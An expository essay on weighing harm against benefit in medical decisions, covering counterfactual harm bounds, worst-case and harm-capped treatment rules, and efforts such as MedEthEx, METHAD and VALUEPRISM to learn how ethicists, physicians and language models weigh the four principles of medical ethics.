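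If 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of being sick, treating them all gives the 100 sick patients 150 QALYs and takes 90 from the 900 well ones, for a net gain of 60. If harm caused by treatment has a weight of 3, the 90 QALYs lost count as 270, which is more than the 150 gained, so the clinician should treat nobody. The patients as a group then miss out on the net gain of 60 QALYs so that the clinician does not cause the smaller loss of 90.

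The phrase "on balance" in the definition affects the result. If the drug also gives sick patients side effects that lose them 0.1 QALY, they are still much better off with it, so they are not harmed under the definition. Someone who thinks every injury from a drug should count three times, even in patients it helps overall, would reduce B to 1.3, and the threshold would then be 0.3/1.6, or 18.8%.

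The assumption that every sick patient gains matters too. The 1.5 could be an average that includes some bad reactions. If the treatment caused one sick patient in ten to lose 2 QALYs, and the others gained enough to keep the average at 1.5, the ordinary threshold would still be 6.25%, but the threshold with a harm weight of 3 would be 21.4%.

### Why a trial cannot measure the share harmed

To find out whether such reactions happen, a researcher would have to see the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment, but a trial shows only one outcome for each patient. Suppose 60% of treated patients survive and 50% of untreated ones. Many different populations would produce these figures, and the table shows three, each with 100 patients.

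| | Treatment kills nobody | The two outcomes are unrelated | Treatment kills as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Saved by treatment | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed by treatment | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Die either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Value per patient, harm weight 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Value per patient, harm weight 2 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

In every column, 60 patients survive with treatment and 50 without. The share harmed could be anywhere from zero to 40%, the share who die with treatment. With a harm weight of 1, the share harmed doesn't affect the value of treating. With a weight of 2, treating could be worth anything from +0.10 to −0.30 per patient. A larger trial would only measure the 60% and 50% survival rates more precisely.

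The upper bound on the share of patients harmed by treatment is the share who survive untreated or the share who die with treatment, whichever is smaller. The lower bound is zero if treatment improves survival, and otherwise equals the fall in survival. The bounds are sometimes narrow enough to show whether treatment is worthwhile. If survival is 95% with treatment and 85% without, treatment harms at most 5% of patients, and if harm has a weight of 2, treatment is worth at least +0.05. Dividing patients into groups with more predictable outcomes can narrow the bounds. But they meet at a single number only if everyone, or no one, survives in one arm of the trial. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue against the whole approach and call this condition "a most unusual state of affairs".

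Researchers can also narrow the bounds with assumptions. The right-hand column requires that everyone who would die untreated survives with treatment, which is unlikely because frail patients tend to do badly either way. If people who do well untreated are at least as likely as others to do well with treatment, the share harmed cannot exceed the 20% in the middle column. This still leaves a range from +0.10 to −0.10. Sawant and Stensrud point out in *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) that nobody can test such assumptions, because they concern the same patient's outcomes with and without treatment, and only one of the two ever occurs.

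### Choosing by the worst case

Ben-Michael and colleagues choose a treatment rule by looking at the worst value it could have within the bounds. They compare this with some alternative, and the choice of alternative matters a lot. In the example with 50% survival without treatment and a harm weight of 2, their formulas give these results:

| Alternative | Survival with treatment needed before treating |
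|---|---|
| Treating everyone | 50% |
| The best possible rule, if the share harmed were known | 66.7% |
| Treating nobody | 75% |

The rule in the bottom row is the most cautious, as it allows treatment only when treatment is sure to be at least as good as doing nothing. The middle row uses minimax regret, which chooses the option that could fall short of the alternative by the smaller amount. At 60% survival, treating could be worse than not treating by 0.30, and not treating could be worse than treating by at most 0.10, so this rule leaves the patient untreated. A clinician who used treating everyone as the baseline would treat.

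Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object that this adds another subjective choice, which someone maximising ordinary expected utility doesn't have to make. In this example, that choice matters as much as the harm weight. Two hospitals could agree on the trial results and on a weight of 2 and still choose different patients to treat.

### Heart catheters and a drug dose

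Ben-Michael and colleagues tried their method on right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. The data came from an observational study of 5,735 intensive care patients, published in 1996, in which 2,184 had the procedure. After adjusting for social and health characteristics, the team estimated that it raised the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The procedure can still lead to life-saving treatment for some patients, so the team looked for a rule to identify those patients. They fixed the value of saving a life at 1 and varied the loss from causing a death between 0.5 and 2.

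One set of rules used only the patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. With equal weights, the rule assigned the catheter to patients without an order whose chance of survival was below 50%, and to nobody with an order. As the weight on harm rose, the cutoff for the rule compared with treating nobody fell until no one received the catheter. At a weight of 0.5, the rule compared with treating everyone assigned it to nearly all patients without an order and most of those with one, although the average effect on them was negative. The minimax regret rule changed less in both directions.

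Another set of rules used small decision trees built from ten clinical variables. Giving almost everyone the catheter could harm up to 30% of patients, while giving it to almost no one could fail to save up to 25%. The rule with equal weights might harm up to 6% and fail to save just over 18%, and it had lower expected mortality than either extreme. These percentages are upper bounds, and the true shares could be far smaller. The bounds are valid only if the 1996 study recorded everything that influenced both who got a catheter and who died. Doctors tend to use invasive procedures on their sickest patients, so gaps in the records could make the catheter look more dangerous than it is.

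Richens and colleagues also studied how to choose a dose, rather than whether to treat. They used a published model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. Harm here means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. The average improvement was greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, which is a harm weight of 101, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the dose with the greatest average improvement, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm. A somewhat lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and gave up 2% of the effect, and giving up 0.2% was enough to halve the harm.

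There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, Richens and colleagues could calculate harm exactly only because they assumed that the model's equations describe how each patient would respond at every dose. The trials behind the model could not confirm that assumption, for the same reason that the 60% and 50% survival rates don't show who was harmed. Second, the harm weight is very large, which Richens and colleagues justify by saying that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. In the running example, a weight of 101 would raise the threshold to 87%, so the clinician would leave patients with an 80% chance of disease untreated.

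### Is this what non-maleficence means?

Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that counterfactual harm is the harm that medical ethics forbids. They cite Beauchamp and Childress, who extend non-maleficence to imposing risks of harm as well as inflicting it. Where outcomes are uncertain, a clinician breaches the duty by falling short of a "standard of due care". For example, two treatments may have the same death rate in a trial and both become accepted practice, even though some patients would die with one and live with the other. Whichever treatment the doctor chooses will probably cause some counterfactual harm compared with the alternative, yet either choice meets the standard of care. If meeting that standard is what non-maleficence requires, counterfactual harm can't be the harm it forbids.

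Sarvet and Stensrud describe an alternative called interventionist harm. A doctor causes it by giving a patient a treatment that has lower expected utility than no treatment among patients with the same known characteristics. A trial can measure this kind of harm. Using this definition amounts to using ordinary expected utility, with a harm weight of 1.

One reply is to make the standard of care the default. Richens and colleagues allow this, and suggest using standard clinical practice as the comparison when judging whether a doctor was negligent. If standard practice in the running example is to treat, then withholding treatment is the action that needs justifying, and it harms the sick patients. A weight of 3 then multiplies B instead of H, so the threshold falls to 0.1/4.6, or 2.2%, instead of rising to 16.7%. A committee that adopts a harm weight must therefore also say which action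 is the default. The reply only partly answers the objection, because due care doesn't favour either of two equally accepted treatments, but a weight above 1 still favours whichever one is the default.

I think a better reply is that someone has to set the standard of care, which means deciding how many deaths from a treatment are acceptable for each life it saves. The idea of due care doesn't specify that number. A guideline committee that considers it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one could give deaths caused by treatment a weight above 1 when it sets the standard. Individual doctors would then meet their duty by following the standard. The objection does show that the weight can't be derived from the words "do no harm", so the committee has to choose it and defend it.

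Supporters of the extra weight also have to defend its consequences. Sarvet and Stensrud note that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will in general lead to more deaths than one that simply minimises them. If 60% of patients survive with treatment and 50% without it, withholding treatment means ten more deaths per 100 patients. A supporter can answer that deaths caused by doctors are worse than deaths they fail to prevent, much as many people think it wrong to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. But Sarvet and Stensrud add that no one will ever know which patients the treatment killed, so no one can check afterwards whether the policy achieved its aim. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided".

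Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend giving extra weight to harm, describe a case in which ordinary analysis seems to miss harm. A drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. Combining a trial with records of what patients chose for themselves shows that the drug harms no women, but that it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reanalysed the figures for men and found that the drug lowers the death rate by 70 points among those who would choose it and raises it by 70 points among those who would not. A doctor could therefore ask each man whether he wants the drug and treat him accordingly, without using a harm weight. They also prove that, with the same data, the ordinary and counterfactual approaches always agree on whether there is evidence of any harm. This removes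 one argument for counterfactual methods, but it does not settle how much weight the harm should get. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, interpret Mueller and Pearl's proposal as a generalisation of the ordinary rule, which is the case where the harm weight is 1.

### Chance, and circles

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, raise a different problem. In their example, people must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and a better one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, then out of every 42 people, switching to the second gun saves 6 on average and kills 5 who would have survived the first. With the first gun as the default, weighting harm more than 1.2 times as heavily as benefit therefore favours keeping it. Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is to treat each person's outcome as a probability instead of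 a fixed fact. Switching then improves everyone's chances and counts as harming nobody.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends the original rule by applying the same numbers to bail decisions. About 86% of arrestees would avoid rearrest under cash bail, compared with 83% if released without it, and preferring release no longer seems absurd. This shows that the setting matters, but not which setting medicine resembles. If a drug kills people with a particular gene, it makes sense to say that it would harm those patients and not others. If the drug can cause a bleed in anyone who takes it, every patient faces a risk, and Gelman and Mikhaeil's version seems closer to the truth. Most side effects probably depend on both the patient's traits and chance.

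With more than two options, counting the people harmed can lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud constructed an example with three ways of handling latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

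They rank the outcomes from worst to best as death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent disease, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects. By this ranking, strong antibiotics benefit at least half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics benefit at least half compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who switched whenever benefit was at least as likely as harm would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment by the same test.

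The circle arises because the test counts a small improvement the same as a rescue from death. It disappears if the analyst gives each outcome a utility and uses the size of each gain and loss. Every switch accepted at a harm weight of 1 or more then raises expected utility or leaves it unchanged, so a series of switches cannot end at a worse option than the one it started from. Measuring all three options against one fixed default also prevents circles. However, Sawant and Stensrud show that two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes the same way can put the three options in opposite orders.

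### Putting a cap on harm

Some people may find it easier to set a limit on how many patients a policy harms than to say how much worse one kind of death is than another. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) maximise the average outcome while keeping the share of patients harmed, relative to the policy already in use, below a fixed cap. Because nobody can measure that share, they apply the cap to its upper bound. When the outcome is simply good or bad, the best solution is to score each group of patients by dividing the gain from switching to the best treatment for that group by the largest share the switch could harm. The groups with the highest scores switch first, until the cap is reached. Patients who switch all get the best treatment for their group, rather than an intermediate one.

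Their worked example has two kinds of patient and three treatments, which makes six groups of equal size. Two groups already have their best treatment. The other four are:

| Patients and current treatment | Good outcome now | Good outcome after switching | Gain | Largest share harmed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| Type 1, treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 45 points | 20% | 2.3 |
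| Type 2, treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8.0 |
| Type 2, treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 30 points | 5% | 6.0 |

Ranking the groups by score puts both type 2 groups first, because so few of those patients do badly after switching that few can have been harmed. Ranking by gain alone would put the type 1 patients on treatment 0 first. If the cap is 2% of all patients, following the scores switches both type 2 groups and 13% of the type 1 patients on treatment 0, and good outcomes rise by 12.8 points overall. Ranking by gain would reach the cap after switching four-fifths of the type 1 patients on treatment 0, and good outcomes would rise by 6.7 points.

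Ben-Michael and colleagues show that capping harm corresponds to giving it some weight. Here, the last group to switch has a score of 3.3, so this cap corresponds to a harm weight of about 4.3. A committee could calculate this weight before adopting the cap, to check that its members agree with it.

Scauda and colleagues also applied their scores to I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial, using data on 987 patients in ten treatment arms. The good outcome was a pathologic complete response, meaning that no invasive cancer remained after drug treatment. Among patients with triple-negative tumours, 19% responded in the control arm and 66% with pembrolizumab. Ranking the possible switches by worst-case harm gave a noticeably different order from ranking them by average gain, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Both rankings were unreliable in simulations with groups as small as the real ones, where only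 about half of the switches that belonged in the top three or top six were placed there. The trial also adjusted its randomisation as results came in, so the raw response rates may not show each drug's effect. Scauda and colleagues warn against using the results as clinical advice.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) addresses the problem of small samples. For each patient, its method tests the hypothesis that treatment would cause harm, and recommends treatment only if the evidence against harm is strong enough. With data from a randomised trial, the method keeps the probability of treating and harming a new patient below a chosen limit, however wrong the prediction model is. With a limit of 5%, treatment would harm at most 50 of the next 1,000 patients on average. Treating a random 5% of patients would also meet this limit, but with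 a good prediction model and enough data, the method approaches the best average outcome possible within it.

All these caps measure benefit and harm on a single outcome, so they can miss other harms. In I-SPY2, a patient whose tumour disappears but whose heart is damaged by the drug counts as helped and not harmed. A hospital could combine tumour response and side effects into one utility, as QALYs do. Another option, from *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), is to calculate separate bounds for the harm that comes through side effects and cap only that harm. A cap on the whole population also doesn't protect any particular group. In the worked example, a 2% cap could be met even if all the harm fell on type 2 patients. Separate caps for each group would prevent this, but the simple ranking by score would then no longer give the best policy.

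## Learning the weights of the four principles from judged cases

People who cannot say how much harm should count against benefit may still be able to say what a doctor should do for a particular patient. Researchers can collect many such judgements and look for the weights that best reproduce them, much as health economists derive utilities from choices between states of health. In the running example, suppose a committee would treat patients with a 20% risk of the invented disease but not those with a 10% risk. Treating is right when pB is more than (1 − p)wH, which means the harm weight w is below 15p/(1 − p). This limit is 3.75 at a 20% risk and 1.67 at a 10% risk, so the committee's harm weight lies between 1.67 and 3.75. If the committee would also treat patients with a 15% risk, the upper limit falls to 2.65.

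This calculation needs agreed values for B and H. Several teams have tried to learn weights for the principles themselves from cases whose outcomes nobody has measured in QALYs.

### Four judgements about refused treatment

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) starts from the seven prima facie duties listed by the British philosopher W. D. Ross, which include beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. When duties conflict, Ross's only advice is to use intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then justify whatever they liked by calling the duty that favours it the most important. They proposed to learn a rule from cases on which ethicists agree.

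Their program, MedEthEx, handles one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and the clinician can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions on non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, from −2 for seriously violating the principle to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, for example because the patient believes a false rumour. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases.

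Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. The table shows the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, so a positive number means trying again scored higher.

| Case | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-held religious grounds | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| 2. Refuses a drug that would only ease symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
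| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, convinced that the cancer is gone | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| 4. Refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for if-then rules that fit every correct example and no incorrect one. The correct examples were four cases, and the incorrect ones were the same cases with the two actions swapped. The program found four rules, and an action is preferred if it meets any one of them. Under one rule, an action is preferred if it is at least 1 point better on non-maleficence and at most 2 points worse on autonomy, whatever its score on beneficence. Together, the rules mean that the clinician should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or a large loss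 of benefit. They also cover the other 14 cases.

Anderson and colleagues used rules because they thought fixed weights could not express how the duties relate to each other. Their own cases support this. Suppose the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are n, b and a. In case 3, trying again to change the patient's mind is right, so 2n + 2b must be more than 2a, and a must be less than n + b. In case 1, accepting the patient's decision is right, so 3a must be more than 4n + 4b, and a must be more than a third larger than n + b. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

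The scoring of autonomy causes the problem. A fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than a partly autonomous one, but the ethicists treat the difference as far more important. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for non-maleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would reproduce the learned rules in all 18 cases. Fixed weights may therefore fail because the scores are wrong.

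Non-maleficence has more weight than beneficence here, which Anderson and colleagues take as support for Ross's view that it is the stronger duty. This weight covers different harms from the harm weight in the running example. MedEthEx counts a preventable death from an untreated infection as a violation of non-maleficence by the clinician who accepts the refusal, so a larger weight on harm gives the clinician more reason to press for treatment. In the running example, a larger harm weight is a reason to withhold treatment. Anyone who borrows a learned weight needs to check which harms it covers.

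The four judgements came from a textbook on surrogate decisions and the project's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues say reflect a general consensus. Their program shows that a few agreed cases can determine a rule for one narrow dilemma, but not whether the rule would work for other dilemmas, which they left to future research.

### A network trained on casebooks

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) tried a wider range of cases in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. Their program, METHAD, advises for or against a medical intervention after staff, ideally together with the patient, answer up to 20 questions. Some questions cover how much the intervention could lengthen, improve, shorten or worsen the patient's life, and how likely each effect is. Others cover the patient's willingness to take risks and ability to decide. If the patient can't decide, there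 are questions about how closely any written instructions fit the situation and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

The answers go into METHAD's fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 named nodes joined by 54 weighted connections. The patient's capacity to decide, for example, has a positive connection to the autonomy node, and a loss of quality of life has a negative one to the non-maleficence node. At each step, every node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of the connections, adds them up and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which it passes on. This repeats until the values settle, and the output node then gives a recommendation between 0 (strongly against the intervention) and 1 (strongly in favour).

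Meier and colleagues learned the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them into new sets and occasionally makes random changes. They trained it on 69 cases from published casebooks. They had also considered court judgements but rejected them because law and ethics can diverge, and they thought surveys of the public could not capture enough detail about each case. Where a casebook gave no answer, the team's own ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend.

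To test the program, the team trained it on two-thirds of the cases and compared its recommendations on the remaining third with the ethicists' answers. They did this for three different splits, with ten trained versions for each, and counted any output of 0.5 or more as approval. METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of those it had not. Agreement on unseen cases varied a lot by type:

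| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

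With so few cases, the overall figure could easily be ten percentage points off in either direction, and the figure for mental health means very little. It is also hard to judge the 75% without knowing how often two ethicists would agree on the same cases.

When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's first recommendations were 0.3 to 0.6 too favourable to treating them against their will. Most training cases paired a large benefit and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and too few included a refusal that settled the matter. The team added variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor, which reduced the error and led to the high agreement on refusals. MedEthEx's cases had raised the same difficulty. In both projects, the ethicists treated an informed refusal as decisive, which a weighted sum of the principles does not do by itself.

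METHAD leaves out justice because including it would have meant choosing among several competing theories of fair distribution. Meier and colleagues explain that these theories emphasise individual freedom, the welfare of the community, equal access or the greatest total well-being, and that health systems differ in which they follow. Britain's health service relies heavily on QALYs, for example, while American health care traditionally gives more room to individual choice. METHAD considers only the individual patient, so its users have to decide for themselves whether a treatment costs too much.

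### METHAD's critics

On the project's website, *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues list 26 published commentaries. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, the team's reply sorts them into those that criticise how the program was built and those that ask whether anyone should use such a program at all.

One of the sharpest responses to METHAD was about its omission of justice. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) argue that a proposal for an ethical algorithm is unethical if it leaves out justice, because social and economic conditions are connected to every other factor in the decision. Their argument is strong when a patient "refuses" a treatment because it is unaffordable, since METHAD could record the refusal as a preference and give it weight under autonomy. But they do not say which theory of justice the program should have used, and a wrong choice could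 have distorted every recommendation. They are more hopeful that software can make procedures fair. They help to develop software for reviewing requests for genetic data, and argue that it treats applicants more consistently because everyone submits the same standard information.

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argue that many of METHAD's inputs are subjective, so two users could describe the same patient differently and get different advice. They also argue that METHAD favours intervention, partly because it has no neutral midpoint and partly because beneficence and non-maleficence both evaluate outcomes, which leaves less room for duties and character.

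The complaint about inputs is hard to answer, since a program can be no more consistent than the people who describe the cases to it. The complaint about the midpoint is weaker, because an output of exactly 0.5 must be rare. Still, choosing a threshold means judging how bad each kind of mistake is. If the output were the probability that ethicists would approve an intervention, a threshold of 0.5 would treat the two mistakes as equally bad (a cost ratio of 1). A hospital could use a higher threshold if it considers unwanted treatment the worse mistake, or have METHAD give no recommendation between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 and send those cases to a committee.

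In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026), who helped create METHAD, now considers 75% agreement far too low for clinical use and would keep such programs for teaching for the time being. Meier also compares METHAD with ChatGPT, which other researchers had asked about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section. ChatGPT discussed all four principles, but its answer implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake would be ethically no different from overriding it for the baby's. Like the first version of METHAD, it gave too little weight to a competent patient's refusal.

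That test dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. A more lasting difference is that METHAD's designers can inspect its weights, while a chatbot's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. So researchers have to study what the language models behind such chatbots recommend across many cases to find out how they weigh the principles.

### Fifty dilemmas for doctors and language models

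*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) did this with VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a newborn delivered at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all treatment to continue, but several clinicians think further procedures would be disproportionate. The doctor must either insert a new line and keep the baby on the ventilator or remove the breathing tube and give comfort care. In the case as described, neither a transfer nor a time-limited trial is possible, and law and hospital policy permit both options.

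GPT 5.2, a language model from OpenAI, drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the decision depended more on medical evidence than on values. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept. Each option's tag for each principle is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. GPT 5.2 proposed the tags, and physicians revised them in 18 cases.

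Twenty-five American physicians then chose an option in every case without seeing the tags. Twelve language models did the same ten times per case, at a setting that lets their answers vary. The physicians often disagreed. Their Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.244. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option.

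In 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent in cases that divided the physicians. When the researchers reworded the value-laden parts of a case without changing their meaning, under 9% of answers changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the original. Reversing the values, for instance by having the patient want the opposite treatment, changed 23% of answers.

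The instructions required the models to pick an option, which could explain part of this consistency. When Chandak and colleagues removed that requirement and retested ten of the models, about 99% of responses still recommended an option. Meier remarked that many chatbots avoid taking a position on such questions. This result conflicts with that remark, at least when the question presents two clear options.

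### From choices to weights

To recover the weights, Chandak and colleagues subtract the second option's tags from the first's. This gives a difference Δ between −2 and +2 for each principle. If p is the probability of choosing the first option, their formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J,

where the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The left-hand side is called the logit of p. It is 0 when both options are equally likely and rises as the first becomes more likely. A standard statistical procedure finds the four weights that best fit someone's choices across the 50 cases.

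Chandak and colleagues then convert the weights to shares that add up to 100%:

share of a principle = exp(w / 0.262) / the sum of the same expression for all four principles.

They chose 0.262 because it came closest to recovering the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. The table gives the shares for the physicians as a group and for six of the models. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each model's shares are from the physicians' and is 0 when they are identical.

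| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 |
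| GPT 5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |

One of the dilemmas shows how the formula works. In a psychiatric emergency, the doctor can hold the patient involuntarily, which promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that the alternative has the opposite tag on every principle. The differences are then +2 for beneficence and non-maleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice, and the logit of choosing the hold is

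2(w_B + w_N − w_A − w_J).

Each weight equals 0.262 times the natural logarithm of its share, plus the same constant for all four principles. The constant cancels because the formula adds two weights and subtracts two. For the pooled physicians, the logarithms are −1.252 for beneficence, −1.911 for non-maleficence, −0.828 for autonomy and −2.048 for justice. Adding the first two and subtracting the others gives −0.287. Multiplying by 2 and by 0.262 gives a logit of −0.15, or a 46% chance of choosing the hold. The same calculation for GPT 5.2 gives a logit of 1.18, or a 76% chance.

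The gap between GPT 5.2 and the physicians is smaller than the table might suggest. GPT 5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy, but in a case that sets one step of beneficence against one step of autonomy, the formula predicts that it would choose beneficence only 65% of the time. The physicians would choose autonomy 53% of the time. Readers can use the shares to compare decision-makers and to find the difference between two weights, but not the ratio between them, so they cannot get a harm weight from the table. Researchers can recover a cost ratio more directly from decisions such as triage, where one action is right for sick patients and another for well ones.

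The formula also misses much of what determines GPT 5.2's answers. In cases like the psychiatric one, where the four differences add up to zero, it never predicts more than a 79% chance that GPT 5.2 will choose a given option. Yet GPT 5.2 gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 80% of cases. Something other than the tags must be making its choices so consistent, possibly the severity of the harm, since a tag of −1 could stand for a painful procedure or a death.

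### Which models differ from the physicians

Individual physicians also differed from the pooled physician shares, so Chandak and colleagues compared each model's distance from those shares with the physicians' own distances. GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Sonar Pro and Kimi K2 were further away than 95% of physicians, though Sonar Pro and Kimi K2 only just passed the cutoff distance of 0.147. The four models' shares for autonomy ranged from 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the pooled physicians.

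For autonomy, the pattern extends beyond these four. Individual physicians' shares for autonomy ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%. Six of the 12 models were below the lowest physician, and all 12 were below the pooled share. This suggests that a patient who strongly wants to make an unusual choice would, on average, get less support from these models than from these physicians. It does not prove that the models undervalue autonomy, because the physicians are not a moral standard and their patients might weigh the principles differently.

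Readers would not learn this from the models' written explanations. The models mentioned most of the principles on both sides of each dilemma, with an average coverage score of 0.86 out of 1, and then recommended the same option almost every time. The weights varied about as much between models as between physicians. A patient who doubts a doctor can get a second opinion from someone with different priorities, but a patient who asks the same model again will usually get the same advice.

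These figures are for particular model versions. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. Its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice that of GPT 5.2, and its distance from the physicians was 0.141, just inside the cutoff. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT 5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases.

### How far to trust the recovered weights

The tags are the weakest part of the method. Eight physicians who had helped to build VALUEPRISM tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of tags. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all, and 17% were about whether the option promoted or violated the principle.

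Chandak and colleagues then recalculated the weights, replacing a tag only when most of the physicians who rated it preferred another one. This changed 38 of the 400 tags. The choices were the same as before, but the top principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only 2. A statement such as "this model puts justice before non-maleficence" therefore depends heavily on who did the tagging. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest away, and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest.

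The estimated weights depend on the statistical method too. The pooled shares come from adding up all the physicians' votes. Chandak and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's weights jointly and pulls each physician's towards a group average. In that average, autonomy's share is 55.8% instead of 43.7%, and justice's is 5.0% instead of 12.9%. With this method, four more language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, probably fall outside the physicians' range. Fifty choices are often too few to estimate an individual physician's weights precisely, and only 11 of the 25 physicians had weights that differed significantly from equal weights.

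The physicians were a convenience sample, recruited mainly through American academic medical centres, who volunteered about an hour of their time. Doctors elsewhere might weigh family wishes or the fair use of resources differently. OpenAI paid for part of the research, and its model wrote the first drafts of the cases. This did not obviously favour the company, since its own model ended up furthest from the physicians.

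### Can anyone weigh the principles?

All three projects assume that a principle has a weight, or at least a stable place in a rule, that carries over from one case to the next. Many defenders of prima facie duties would deny this, because they think weighing the principles means judging how much each matters in the case at hand. In Beauchamp and Childress's library example, the strength of the physician's promise depends on the circumstances. On this view, an average over 50 cases describes past judgements but gives no guidance for the next case.

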